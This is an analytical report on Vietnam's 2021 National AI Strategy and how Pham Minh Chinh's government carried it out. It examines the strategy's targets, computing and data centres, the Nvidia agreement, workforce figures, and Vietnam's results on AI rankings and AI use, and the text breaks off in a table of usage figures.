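# Pham Minh Chinh's government and Vietnam's National AI Strategy to 2030

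## What did the 2021 strategy promise, and who had to deliver it?

The National Strategy on Research, Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 was Vietnam's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). The government issued it on 26 January 2021 as Decision 127/QĐ-TTg, with targets for 2025 and 2030. By 2030, Vietnam was to become a centre for AI innovation in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the world.

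Deputy Prime Minister Vu Duc Dam signed the decision on behalf of Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc, but the government of Phuc's successor, Pham Minh Chinh, had to carry the plan out. The National Assembly elected Chinh ten weeks later, on 5 April 2021, and he held office until 7 April 2026, so he was responsible for nearly all of the first target period and for answering for its results. His successor's government replaced the strategy in August 2026. The Independent's report on the vote, *Vietnam National Assembly selects prime minister, president* (2021), noted that Chinh had been a security official. He had never sat in a cabinet, but senior members of his government already knew the strategy. Dam stayed on as deputy prime minister until January 2023, and Huynh Thanh Dat, minister of science and technology since November 2020, kept that post until February 2025.

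### From Party resolution to ministry task

Vietnam is a one-party state, and its policy starts in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, which sets direction by resolution. A resolution directs the National Assembly and the government to change the law rather than changing it directly, as the law firm Rahmat Lim (2026) explained of a more recent one in *Vietnam signals new direction for foreign investment*. The government then adopts an action programme, the prime minister issues decisions, and ministries and provinces carry them out.

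For AI, these steps took sixteen months. They began with Resolution 52 of September 2019, the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Policies and Regulations on Active Participation in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), which covers digital technology as a whole. It mentions AI once, in a list of research priorities. Chinh was then a member of the Politburo, so he had some part in setting the direction, even if he had none in the plan. In December 2019 the government told the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft an AI strategy. In April 2020 Phuc signed the action programme for the whole resolution, the Government of Vietnam's *Resolution No. 50/NQ-CP* (2020).

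The provinces come last in this chain, and Hanoi has not always been able to rely on them. Nguyen (2024), a fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, quotes a popular saying that the king's order stops at the village gate. He adds that the balance of power has since changed drastically. Under its late leader Nguyen Phu Trong, the Party worked hard to rein in provincial power.

### The numbers, and the missing numbers

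The Ministry of Science and Technology published an English translation of the decision as *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021). It contains these numbered targets:

| Aim | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in ASEAN for AI research, development and application | Top 5 | Top 4 |
| World rank for the same | Top 60 | Top 50 |
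| AI brands with a regional reputation | 5 | 10 |
| National centres for big data storage and high-performance computing | 1 | 3 |
| National AI innovation centres | 2 | 3 |
| Key AI research and training institutions, upgraded or new | 10 | No number |
| Open datasets for AI work | No number | 50 |
| Institutions among ASEAN's 20 leading ones for AI research and training | No number | At least 1 |

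The decision sets no numerical targets for talent, public services, start-ups, investment, scientific papers or patents. On talent, it promises only "high-quality human resources", including engineers and experts in applying AI. In public services, AI is supposed to shorten waiting times and cut costs for citizens by an unspecified amount. Start-ups, investment, papers and patents are simply supposed to increase.

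The ministry originally had figures for most of this. While drafting the strategy in 2020, it wrote a background study, *The Analytical Report Towards a National Strategy of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which proposed fifteen objectives. The final strategy kept several of them without their numbers.

| Aim | Ministry's proposal | Decision 127 |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce | 500 specialists and 5,000 engineers by 2025; 800 and 8,000 by 2030 | No number |
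| Papers and patents | Up 20% a year | "Quickly increase" by 2030 |
| Start-ups and investment | Each up 10% a year | Increase by 2025 |
| Online public services | 10% less waiting, 10% lower cost to the public | Less waiting, lower cost |
| Public administration | 20% less processing time, 10% fewer staff, 20% lower cost | Less processing time, leaner agencies |
| AI brands | 20 at "world-class level" | 5, then 10, at regional level |

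The decision contains no reason for the changes. Apart from the rankings and the brands, most of the remaining numerical targets count centres, institutions and datasets, which a ministry can found or assemble. The dropped targets would have measured whether any of these worked. Vietnam had no talent target for 2025, for example, so nobody could later show that it had missed one.

The workforce proposal may have been modest anyway. According to the ministry's analytical report, four large technology companies (FPT, CMC, Viettel and VNPT) expected to need a combined 7,200 AI engineers over five years. CMC alone accounted for 6,000 of those, which seems to reflect its ambitions more than its hiring plans.

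### Where Vietnam started

According to the analytical report, Vietnam started with "almost negligible" infrastructure for AI. About 700 AI researchers worked in the country, of whom the ministry counted some 300 as experts, and roughly 900 more Vietnamese researchers worked abroad. No Vietnamese institution was among ASEAN's ten best for research and training. National spending on research and development was about 0.4% of GDP. Over the fifteen years to 2020, three state programmes had put 169 billion dong (around $7 million at the 2019 exchange rate) into 96 AI projects.

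Vietnam ranked 70th of 194 countries in 2019, its first appearance in the rankings. The ministry did not name the index beside that figure, but it matches the Government AI Readiness Index, a yearly ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights that appears in the report's bibliography. That index measures how well governments are placed to use AI, rather than AI research. On research, the ministry reported that Vietnam was fifth in ASEAN by number of AI papers between 1996 and 2018, with 2,739 against Singapore's 14,519, and second by AI patent applications, with 372.

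The 2025 target was a place in ASEAN's top five, but Vietnam already ranked fifth by papers and higher by patents. The world target was harder, requiring Vietnam to rise from 70th to 60th by 2025 and to 50th by 2030.

The ministry considered four possible visions. The most modest was to lead middle-income countries in training AI talent, and another was to spread AI through all areas of life by 2030. The ministry recommended the option "with high expectations", which was to become a regional and global centre, arguing that Vietnam had a capable research workforce and a growing market and could draw on technology from abroad. It offered little other justification and did not estimate the cost of any of the four. The weaknesses it listed in the same report (weak computing, scattered data, no senior experts in the AI industry) seem to favour a more modest option.

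### Seventeen bodies and one coordinator

Decision 127 has separate task lists for fifteen ministries, the State Bank and the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology, a state research body. The Ministry of Science and Technology had the most to do. It had to fund research groups and laboratories, run a national AI research programme, develop brands and innovation centres, and revise intellectual property rules. The Ministry of Information and Communications had to open up government data and write rules for sandboxes, in which companies can test new technology under separate legal terms. The Ministry of Education and Training was responsible for courses and curricula, and the Ministry of Planning and Investment had to attract venture capital and foreign technology companies. For most of the others, the decision has a paragraph on using AI in their own field, such as fraud detection at banks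 or number-plate recognition on roads. Provincial governments had to follow the strategy alongside their own development plans.

An appendix contains five programmes, all dated 2020 to 2030:

- training a high-quality AI workforce, under the Ministry of Education and Training
- three national data and computing centres, under the defence and public security ministries and the Academy
- a national science and technology programme on AI, under the Ministry of Science and Technology
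- support for AI companies, under the Ministry of Information and Communications
- open datasets for AI research, under the Ministry of Science and Technology

None of the five has a budget or an intermediate deadline.

Every ministry and province had to send the Ministry of Science and Technology a report before 15 December each year, and that ministry had to send the prime minister an annual summary. It also had to organise a preliminary review of progress up to 2025 and choose the priorities for the years to 2030. The ministry with the most tasks was therefore also responsible for assessing how the tasks had gone, and the decision does not require any of the reports to be published. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of national AI policies that includes Vietnam's strategy under the title *National Strategy on R&D and Application of AI*. The entry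 was last updated in July 2024 and has "No" in the field for evaluation, although the 2025 review was not yet due.

The division of labour did not last beyond the first target period. In February 2025 the National Assembly approved a reorganisation that dissolved six ministries, all with task lists under Decision 127. Information and Communications was the most important of them for AI. Its minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, became Minister of Science and Technology.

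### One target, followed through the text

The analytical report proposed "a number of" large high-performance computing centres, with private partners helping to pay for computing platforms. Such centres link many processors, now mostly graphics processors (GPUs), to train and run AI models. The final decision called for one centre by 2025 and three by 2030.

The task lists use nearly identical sentences to assign the Ministry of National Defence, the Ministry of Public Security and the Academy each a national centre for big data storage and high-performance computing. The appendix groups the three centres into a single project ending in 2030. The strategy does not specify which centre should open first, so no particular body was responsible for delivering the one due in 2025. It also specifies no computing capacity or site.

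They did not specify a sum of money either. Each of the three builders had to estimate its own costs and seek funds under the ordinary budget rules, while the Ministry of Finance had to "balance and arrange" funds for the whole strategy. Two other ministries were responsible for parts of the same work. The Ministry of Information and Communications was to set up computing platforms with private partners, and the Ministry of Science and Technology was to support research on home-grown ones.

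The decision also leaves a gap in access for universities and companies. Two of the three builders are security ministries, whose own uses for such machines include cyber defence and policing. The decision offers universities and companies a network for sharing computing capacity, scheduled for 2030, and instructs the Ministry of Information and Communications to work out how the sharing would happen.

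### Loose measures and ordinary budgets

The ranking targets have a similar problem. Decision 127 sets targets of a top-five and a top-60 ranking for Vietnam "regarding AI research, development and application", but doesn't name an index. The drafters could have named one, as the Communist Party of Vietnam did in Resolution 52, which tied its ranking targets to the Global Innovation Index and the United Nations' assessment of e-government. The omission was defensible, since AI indices were new in 2021 and might not have lasted the ten years of the plan, but it left the government free to choose an index after the results were in. Vietnam had already ranked either second or fifth in ASEAN in the ministry's own figures, depending on what was counted.

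"Brand" is even vaguer. The decision doesn't define the word, set a test of regional prestige or assign anyone to judge it. FPT, its AI platform FPT.AI, or both could count as brands. The official translations also differ. The version on the government's news portal, VGP's *National Strategy On R&D and Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists five "renowned brands" for 2025 and ten "renowned AI centers" for 2030, while the science ministry's version uses "brands" for both years.

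The decision lists the state budget, companies, international donors and "other lawful sources" as funding, without an amount for any of them. There is also a reasonable case for omitting the amounts, because hardware prices change quickly and a ministry would have to draw up a proper project before anyone could estimate its cost. Without set amounts, though, AI had to compete every year with everything else each ministry and province wanted to fund.

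### What the strategy has on risk

The strategy contains very little on AI safety. One of its general orientations is to develop AI in a "human- and enterprise-centered" way, avoiding abuse of technology and harm to lawful rights. Another passage provides for data sharing that does not leak personal data. The Ministry of Justice had to write rules on legal liability. The strategy does not cover testing AI systems before release or reporting accidents.

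Some of this reflects when the strategy was written. In the analytical report, the ministry limited the strategy to specialised systems that learn from data, and called AI with general human-level ability "not feasible in the near future". But it saw more dangers than the decision covers, including job losses for low-skilled workers and crime that uses AI. It also recommended work on designing AI systems to fit ethical and social purposes, which Decision 127 left out.

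Under the strategy, the Ministry of Public Security was responsible for rules on privacy and human rights. It also had orders to use AI in immigration control and in "national public security systems".

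## Were the planned research centres, computing facilities and workforce built?

When the strategy's first target period ended in December 2025, Vietnam had a large new state data centre, several company-built GPU facilities and dozens of universities teaching AI. Whether these meet the targets depends largely on terms that Decision 127 did not define.

| Target for 2025 | What Vietnam had | Result |
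|---|---|---|
| 1 national centre for big data storage and high-performance computing | National Data Centre No. 1, opened August 2025 | Met for storage, unclear for computing |
| 2 national AI innovation centres | A National Innovation Centre for technology in general | Doubtful |
| 10 key AI research and training institutions | About 50 institutions teaching AI by early 2023 | Met on a loose reading |
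| 5 AI brands with a regional reputation | Several large firms with AI products | Cannot be judged |
| A high-quality AI workforce | About 60,000 IT graduates a year | No number to meet |

### The state's data centre

The Ministry of Public Security opened National Data Centre No. 1 at the Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park in Hanoi on 18 August 2025, four months before the deadline. Chinh attended the opening. The centre covers more than 20 hectares, holds 1,300 server racks and took nearly two years to build, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam launches national data center in Hanoi, among SE Asia’s largest* (2025). The technology company FPT helped with consulting and design, according to FPT IS's *Ministry of Public Security launches National Data Center No. 1*.

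The target covered both big data storage and high-performance computing, and the evidence is much better for storage. Thuy Dung's *National Data Center No. 1 opens in Ha Noi* (2025), published on the government's news portal, reported that the centre was the first national-level one with top-tier international certificates. The Ministry of Public Security's *National Data Center requested to master core technologies* (2026) lists these as Uptime Tier IV, TIA-942-C Rated 4 and LEED Gold. The first two concern how well power, cooling and other systems cope with failures, and LEED is an environmental rating for buildings. A data centre could hold all three without having any GPUs. The ministry's account gives no GPU count or cost. A year after the opening, the ministry still described building Vietnamese-language datasets as work for the coming period, and a national network of computing capacity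 as a target for 2030.

The centre probably has some AI hardware by now. VietNamNet's *Vietnam now has 10 AI data centres* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Nguyen Thanh Trung, director of the Telecommunications Authority, named the centre among the operators of the country's AI data centres. This doesn't show what the centre could do in 2025.

It is also unclear who can use the centre. Deputy Minister of Public Security Nguyen Van Long called it shared infrastructure for the political system, citizens and enterprises, but the ministry's account doesn't explain how a university laboratory would get time on it. The sharing network promised for 2030 was still far from ready. In August 2026, a national platform to coordinate computing capacity had only been proposed in a draft, according to Viet Nam News' *Developing AI capabilities suited to Việt Nam’s needs* (2026).

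The project closest to the defence ministry's planned centre was at an earlier stage. Viettel, the ministry's telecommunications company, started building a data centre in 2025 for the government, the ministry, large companies and "national-scale AI deployment", VietNamNet reported. The combined price of this and one other project was about $1 billion, according to Lao Dong's *Viettel invests 1 billion USD to start construction of two key national*. The three national centres were not due until 2030, so the target had not been missed in 2025.

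### Where the GPUs are

The clearest case of working AI hardware from Chinh's term belongs to FPT, a private company. *Nvidia raises Vietnam entity’s capital 11-fold as part of local expansion* (Hai Yen, 2025) reports that in April 2024 FPT announced an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre that trains and runs AI models, with the American chipmaker, alongside a similar one in Japan. By September 2025 FPT was demonstrating the Vietnamese factory, which uses Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs, at an event described in NVIDIA's *‘Vietnam Puts AI at the Center of Its Economic Strategy’*. The investment was about $200 million and the project also covers more than 20 generative AI products, according to Viet Nam News' *AI ecosystem being shaped through Resolution 57* (2026), which does not say how FPT and Nvidia divided the cost.

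Viettel and the conglomerate Vingroup had already invested in high-performance computing by March 2024, according to *L'intelligence artificielle au Vietnam* (2024), a survey of the sector by the Hanoi office of the French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor). The office also found that Vietnamese companies rarely developed the underlying technology, such as chips and algorithms, themselves.

VietNamNet reported that in 2025 Huynh Quang Liem, chief executive of the state-owned telecommunications group VNPT, asked the government to pay for a national GPU infrastructure and let companies run it. His request suggests that the state did not yet have one in operation. By December 2026, VNPT was among the AI data centre operators that Trung named.

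There are two figures for the national total, both from after Chinh left office. Trung's official figure is 10 AI data centres out of 42 data centres of all kinds. Together the 42 could draw about 373 megawatts when full (their designed capacity), an average of under 9 megawatts each. VietNamNet's report of the speech does not define "AI data centre".

Nvidia's figure is less flattering. Viet Nam News' *Nvidia proposes four strategic areas of cooperation with Việt Nam* (2026) reports that Vikram Rao, Nvidia's head of ASEAN business, told the science minister in August 2026 that Vietnam had around 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs, while South Korea, with about half the population, had 50,000 to 60,000. Nvidia sells GPUs and so benefits when a government thinks it has too few, but it is also well placed to know how many it has sold. Five and a half years after Decision 127, the company recommended that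 Vietnam write a national plan for expanding AI computing to serve government agencies, businesses and universities.

An outside press report from December 2026, *Vietnam's data center ambitions take shape with a $480 million data center* (Ganglani, 2026), similarly described the country as "playing catch-up to the rest of the region". It cited a market research firm's estimate that Vietnam's whole data centre market was worth $1.0 billion in 2025.

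### What Nvidia agreed to

Chinh was more visibly involved with Nvidia than with any other part of the strategy. His visit to its California headquarters in September 2023 started more than a year of talks, according to The Investor's *US tech giant Nvidia to build AI research, data centers in Vietnam*. In Hanoi on 5 December 2024, he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, watched Minister of Planning and Investment Nguyen Chi Dung and Nvidia executive vice president Jay Puri sign an agreement.

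The government announced an AI research and development centre and an AI data centre, but accounts differ on Nvidia's role in the data centre. Viet Nam News' *NVIDIA to build AI research and data centres in VN* had Nvidia developing both. But at the ceremony Dung called the data centre Viettel's, with technology from Nvidia, according to VGP's *NVIDIA to establish AI research and development center in Viet Nam* (2024). NVIDIA's press release (2024) announced the research centre, which was to focus on software, but did not mention a data centre or give the cost, opening date or number of staff. Nvidia's firm public commitment was therefore to one software centre, and the data centre looks more like a Viettel project with Nvidia as an important supplier.

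Nvidia's research centre in Hanoi exists and is growing. Marc Knapper, the US ambassador to Vietnam when the parties signed the agreement, cited Nvidia in VnExpress' *Ván cược AI Việt Nam 'hậu Jensen Huang'* (2026), writing that the centre grew by about 90% between 2025 and 2026 and that its engineers contribute to the company's core global programmes. He did not give a headcount, so it is unclear how many people the centre added.

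The data centre was still not complete. In November 2026 Knapper, who now runs an advisory firm, named it as the kind of project that upheaval in Nvidia's leadership could slow.

Larger sums have also been linked to Nvidia, mostly for factories. In late 2024, Vietnamese officials spoke of commitments worth several billion dollars to move parts of Nvidia's supply chain to Vietnam, with about 4,000 direct jobs. Hai Yen (2026), in *Nvidia expands Vietnam hiring as Foxconn emerges as potential high-end GPU manufacturing*, found Nvidia advertising dozens of posts, including test engineers, factory planners and inventory specialists. Those jobs may well be worth more to the economy than a research centre, but they don't count towards any of the strategy's research targets. Nvidia's Vietnamese subsidiary had a charter capital of only $1.1 million after an elevenfold increase in August 2025, but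 charter capital is the owners' registered contribution and doesn't measure what Nvidia spends in the country.

Another American chip company, Qualcomm, announced a research and development centre in June 2025 and opened it in Hanoi nearly a year later, according to TechNode Global (2026). Qualcomm described it as its third-largest such centre, after those in India and Ireland.

### Innovation centres and universities

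The strategy's two "national innovation centres for AI" are harder to identify. The closest match is the National Innovation Centre, which the government founded in 2019, more than a year before Decision 127, to support start-ups and technology of all kinds. Its AI work includes taking part in the Nvidia agreement, running training with Google, and publishing a study of Vietnam's AI economy in June 2025 with the Japan International Cooperation Agency and the Boston Consulting Group. Even on a generous reading that treats it as an AI centre, it is only one of the two. The foreign companies' laboratories could count as the second only if "national" means located in Vietnam.

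There is a stronger case that Vietnam met its target of ten key research and training institutions. France's Direction générale du Trésor counted about fifty higher education institutions offering AI courses by early 2023, some with foreign partners. Several universities had also set up joint research or training centres. The Direction ranked Vietnam National University in Ho Chi Minh City first for research output, with 170 AI publications in 2021, followed by Hanoi University of Science and Technology and two others.

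But not every institution that teaches AI is a "key" one, and advanced research and training were still small in scale. At the end of 2025, the Information Technology Institute of Vietnam National University, Hanoi, recommended that the university invest in creating AI centres of excellence. The institute said it admitted ten new doctoral candidates across its subjects that year, its largest intake so far.

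### Counting the workforce

The government first proposed a workforce target in the May 2025 draft, which called for 50,000 specialists. Nearly all the available workforce figures cover information technology (IT) as a whole, so they don't show the size of the AI workforce.

The Direction générale du Trésor put the IT workforce at 400,000 engineers in 2024, with more than 50,000 graduates joining each year, and reported that this met only a quarter of demand. A year later, a National Innovation Centre study found that over 150 universities taught IT and produced more than 60,000 graduates a year, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam leads region in AI application with 20% annual growth*. It is unknown how many of these graduates can build an AI system, but the share was probably low in 2022, when the Direction générale du Trésor reported that data science and AI classes were among the smallest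 in university IT departments.

The French office cited two estimates of the number of AI specialists specifically. The first, which it credited to the World Intellectual Property Organization, is 700 researchers and 300 experts. These are the same as the science ministry's starting figures, so they probably can't be used to measure progress since then. The second, from academic articles, is 2,000 researchers. The two estimates probably use different definitions, so the gap between them may not mean that the number of researchers nearly tripled.

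Short courses reached far more people. The National Innovation Centre and Google gave basic AI training to students at 80 universities and colleges. By September 2025 Nvidia counted more than 21,000 people in Vietnam enrolled in its Deep Learning Institute, which offers technical courses, and more than 61,000 developers using its platform. The enrolment figure doesn't show how many people finished a course, and many of the developers may do no AI work at all. The figures are still good evidence of what seems to have been widespread interest. Vietnam had less success attracting senior people from abroad, and the French office judged its programmes for doing so "very little effective".

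### The Information Technology Institute's survey

The same Hanoi institute made the broadest attempt to find out what organisations had. On 31 December 2025, the last day of the first target period, it presented an annual report on AI in Vietnam. It had gathered data for 2023 to 2025 from 50 enterprises, 127 research and higher education institutions and 142 organisations using AI.

The main finding of a paper from a state university was that data infrastructure, computing capacity and skilled staff were still unevenly distributed across regions and organisations. The paper also described the gap between policy and practice as a major challenge.

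VietNamNet published some of the figures while the AI law was still a draft. Among sectors supplying AI, IT had 31%, finance and banking 22% and education 17%. On the demand side, finance had 26%, education 23%, manufacturing 21%, health care 16% and transport 15%. VietNamNet did not explain what these are percentages of. It gave the sample as "nearly 500" businesses and organisations, but the institute's three groups add up to 319. VietNamNet may have used an earlier version of the report.

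The institute's announcement does not explain how it chose the survey's respondents. The largest group consists of organisations that already used AI, so the survey can't yield a national adoption rate and probably makes the country look better equipped than it is. The finding that computing and staff are uneven is more credible as a result, since even organisations using AI reported or showed this. The recommendations deserve more caution because the institute would be among the beneficiaries of the long-term investment it wants in computing and research programmes at universities.

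### Research money and start-ups

It is difficult to tell how much state research funding went to AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology had its own AI research plan for 2018 to 2025. The OECD's policy catalogue lists the plan as complete in its entry *Decision about Plan for AI R&D* (2025). As evidence of results, the entry cites a forum with more than 2,000 participants and the use of AI in Ho Chi Minh City's smart-city work. It gives no budget and lists no products, although one of the plan's two aims was to make AI products in Vietnam.

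The government wanted to raise investment in science and technology from 0.53% of GDP in 2020 to between 1.2% and 1.5% by 2025, according to the Direction générale du Trésor. In 2025 Minister Nguyen Manh Hung announced that 3% to 4% of the national budget would go to science, innovation and digital transformation over five years, including an unspecified share for AI.

Private investment started from a very low base. The French office gave these totals for AI investment from 2016 to 2021:

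| Country | AI investment, 2016–2021 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | $4.7 billion |
| Indonesia | $940 million |
| Malaysia | $187 million |
| Thailand | $170 million |
| Philippines | $67 million |
| Vietnam | $47 million |

VietNamNet reported that funding for Vietnamese AI firms then rose from $10 million in 2023 to $80 million in 2024. The 2024 figure was higher than the total for the six years in the table combined. The National Innovation Centre's study ranked Vietnam second in Southeast Asia in 2024 for both the number of AI start-ups and capital invested.

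Some of Vietnam's rise from last of six countries to second in three years may be an artefact of the data. The two sources may not count the same things, and the totals are so small that a couple of large deals can move a country several places. The National Innovation Centre also has an interest in a favourable ranking, because it exists to promote Vietnamese start-ups. Vietnam's position has probably improved, though. Nvidia's support programme for start-ups had more than 100 Vietnamese members in December 2024 and more than 180 nine months later.

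### Which firms could be the five brands?

FPT is the strongest candidate for an AI brand with a regional reputation, since it has its own AI products and announced AI factories in two countries. The other candidates are weaker. Viettel, VNPT, Zalo (a messaging service) and Vingroup's research company VinAI were all developing language models for Vietnamese, which could be valuable at home but have an obvious disadvantage in Jakarta or Bangkok. Four start-ups had reached valuations of $1 billion or more by 2024, including the payment companies MoMo and VNPay, but the Direction générale du Trésor judged AI peripheral to the business of all four.

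VinBrain, Vingroup's medical AI company, was another candidate. Its DrAid software helps doctors read X-rays, though in early 2024 Vietnamese rules still confined it to pilots. Nvidia bought the company in December 2024, which reflects well on its engineers but leaves Vietnam with one fewer brand of its own.

Statements from the industry suggest that Vietnam missed its target of having five AI products with a reputation in the ASEAN market by 2025. In August 2026 Nvidia offered to help Vietnamese AI products gain a stronger foothold in that market. Four months later Dang Tung Son, chief executive of the technology group CMC, complained that much of the value from Vietnam's tens of millions of daily AI users goes to foreign organisations. According to VGP's *Gov't approves National AI Strategy*, the new strategy sets a target of at least ten Vietnamese AI brands, the same number that Decision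 127 had set for 2030.

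## Did Vietnam reach its ranking targets, and how widely was AI used?

Vietnam reached both of its 2025 ranking targets on the Government AI Readiness Index. It ranked 45th in the world, where the target was the top 60, and fifth in ASEAN, where the target was the top five. It was also already within its 2030 world target of the top 50, but one place short of its 2030 ASEAN target.

The ASEAN result is fragile because it depended on a late correction to the data and on how the index weights its parts. The index also measures governments, while the target was about AI research, development and application. Decision 127 set no numerical targets for the use of AI, so the evidence on it is more scattered.

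### The rankings year by year

| Edition | World place | Place in ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70 | 6 |
| 2020 | 76 | 7 |
| 2021 | 62 | 6 |
| 2022 | 55 | 6 |
| 2023 | 59 | 5 |
| 2024 | 55 or better | 5 |
| 2025 | 45 | 5 |

The rankings up to 2022 come from a table by ASEAN (2024). For 2024, Databoks' *Singapore the most AI ready East Asian nation* gives Vietnam's score (61.42) but not its world rank. Vietnam scored higher that year than the Philippines, which must have ranked 56th, because Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported that it then climbed seven places to 49th. Vietnam therefore ranked 55th or better in 2024.

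Vietnam first met its world ranking target in 2022, three years early, and entered ASEAN's top five in 2023. It passed the Philippines that year but fell four places worldwide, even though its score rose from 53.96 to 54.48, according to BAVUTEX's *Việt Nam xếp thứ 5 Đông Nam Á* (2024). Vietnam may have fallen partly because Oxford Insights ranked 193 countries instead of 181.

Some outlets reported a much better result for 2023. *Government ranks 39th in AI readiness* (Bình Minh, 2024) described a rise of 19 places to 39th. This is a misprint, because the article gives the same score of 54.48 that DTiNews reported alongside 59th place, and a rise of 19 places from 55th would end at 36th.

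### A new method and a correction

The last rise in the table is not a like-for-like gain. Until 2024 the index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars (government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure), according to the Tashkent Times (2025). For 2025, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) at Oxford Insights asked a broader question, which was how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". They scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars:

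- Policy Capacity: a clear national policy, with resources and international cooperation behind it
- Governance: principles and rules that protect people's rights
- AI Infrastructure: computing, data and the technical systems around them
- Public Sector Adoption: testing and expanding AI in government, and delivering services online
- Development and Diffusion: the AI industry, research, skills and the spread of AI through the economy
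- Resilience: handling the social, economic and security risks

Vietnam's score fell from 61.42 to 59.98 between the two editions while its place improved. Neither movement means much, given the change of method.

Oxford Insights also published the 2025 results twice. In the first version, from December 2025, Vietnam ranked 57th in the world and sixth in ASEAN, as Cruz reported. On those figures it would have met its world target but missed its ASEAN one. Oxford Insights replaced that version in January 2026, saying in a footnote that it had contained "incorrect scores and rankings". The correction raised Vietnam twelve places and lowered Indonesia four, which put Vietnam one place ahead of Indonesia.

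The table below has both sets of places, with the corrected scores for two of the pillars. The last column is a simple average of all six corrected pillar scores.

| Country | Place, December 2025 | Place, corrected | Policy Capacity | Governance | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | 7 | 85.00 | 78.30 | 78.5 |
| Thailand | 32 | 34 | 88.00 | 70.44 | 65.1 |
| Malaysia | 37 | 38 | 80.50 | 78.48 | 63.0 |
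| Philippines | 49 | 43 | 84.50 | 83.34 | 64.8 |
| Vietnam | 57 | 45 | 53.50 | 88.05 | 60.4 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 | 77.00 | 61.25 | 62.4 |

Oxford Insights weights the pillars unequally in its overall score. With equal weights, Vietnam would rank sixth in ASEAN, behind Indonesia, and in the mid-50s worldwide, so it would meet the 2025 world target but miss the 2025 ASEAN target and the 2030 world target. Equal weights aren't any more correct than Oxford Insights' own, but a result that changes with a reasonable choice of weights is a weak basis for declaring success. The 2025 world target is the only one of the four that Vietnam meets under the first release, the corrected release and equal weights alike.

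The pillar scores are also very uneven. Vietnam's Governance score is the highest of the six countries and higher than that of the United States (82.50), but its Policy Capacity score is by far the lowest of the six. This is awkward for the 2021 strategy, since Policy Capacity covers having a clear national AI policy and assigning resources to it. The strategy's lack of a budget may partly explain the low score, as may its age, because several neighbours had updated their plans by 2025 while Vietnam's replacement was still to come. Within infrastructure, Vietnam scored only 10.66 out of 100 for computing capacity, according to a Shanghai study of the country's AI industry, *越南人工智能产业报告* (2026).

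### Can this index settle the target?

Vietnam has gained places in the index for planning as well as for results. In 2021 it rose 14 places, its largest one-year gain in the series. Ly Hoang Tung, deputy head of the science ministry's high-tech department, attributed the rise to the publication of the national AI strategy, according to VnExpress' *Vietnam climbs 14 places in AI readiness ranking*. He was probably right, at least in part, because one of the criteria at the time was whether a government had a strategic vision for AI. Vietnam could therefore move towards its ranking target by publishing the strategy that set it, before ministries had carried out any of the strategy's tasks.

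Two of the six pillars in the 2025 edition, "Development and Diffusion" and "Public Sector Adoption", are fairly close to "research, development and application". Vietnam scored 47.03 on the first, ranking 36th in the world and fourth in ASEAN. It scored 73.21 on the second, also ranking fourth in ASEAN, just behind Indonesia. On these two pillars, Vietnam did slightly better than on the whole index and had already reached its regional target for 2030.

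In *Judicious Use of AI Can Help Vietnam Become a High-income Country* (2026), the World Bank economist Hai-Anh Dang reads the same scores more pessimistically. Dang contrasts the 88 for Governance with the 47 for Development and Diffusion and concludes that the state is ready but the production system is not. Comparing raw scores across pillars can mislead, because most countries score low on Development and Diffusion. Estonia, 21st overall, has 46.01. Dang's other evidence is stronger. Research and development spending was still about 0.4% of GDP, as it was when the ministry drafted the strategy, and foreign-owned firms assembling hardware for export earned 87% of the digital technology industry's revenue. Dang also finds that Vietnam's overall score is about 21 points higher than its income per person would predict, one of the ten largest such gaps in the world.

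Direct measures of research are mostly favourable. Vietnamese researchers published 134 AI papers in 2010, about 520 a year by 2017–2018 and more than 4,000 in 2023, according to a UNESCO assessment reported by VnEconomy (2025). Vietnam ranked 26th in the world for AI publications in 2022, already well within the 2030 target. VnEconomy calls this a leap from fifth place in ASEAN in 1996–2018, but that compares a world ranking with a regional one. Paper counts also don't measure quality, and AI publishing grew quickly in many other countries over the same period.

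OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* cites Stanford University figures that place Vietnam 49th in the world and third in ASEAN, after Singapore and Malaysia, for AI patents granted per 100,000 inhabitants in 2023. Those ranks would meet all four ranking targets, including the 2030 ones. It is harder to call this progress, because the ministry had already ranked Vietnam second in ASEAN before the strategy began, though by patent applications rather than patents granted per person.

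Vietnam therefore met its ranking targets on most of the available measures, and it was close to meeting some of them from the start. The strategy may have helped with papers and patents, but these rankings don't separate its effect from the effects of growing universities, foreign investment or the worldwide AI boom.

One widely publicised ranking does not help to show whether Vietnam met its targets, because it is based on an opinion survey. In July 2025 the ministry promoted Vietnam's sixth place out of 40 countries in *Viet Nam makes remarkable stride on Global AI Index* (2025), saying that the result affirmed the country's position as ready for the AI era. The survey, which others call the World AI Index 2025, is by WIN, an international network of market research firms. In Vietnam, Indochina Research questioned 900 people in four major cities between December 2024 and January 2025.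 According to VOV World, the score is an average of seven indicators: usage, trust, acceptance, efficiency, usability, comfort and interest. Vietnam came third on trust.

The survey measures trust in AI rather than the ability to build it, so a country could rank first without employing any AI researchers. The sample also leaves out rural residents, and because the survey covers only 40 countries, it can't show whether Vietnam is in the world's top 60.

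### How many people and companies used AI?

The best figures on use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI tools from data that software collects automatically. Dang reproduces the estimates for 147 economies. These are the figures for the six largest ASEAN economies:

| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
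| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Vietnam | 21.2% | 23.5% | 26.5% |
| Malaysia | 18.3% | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| Philippines | 17.1% | 18.3% | 20.1% |
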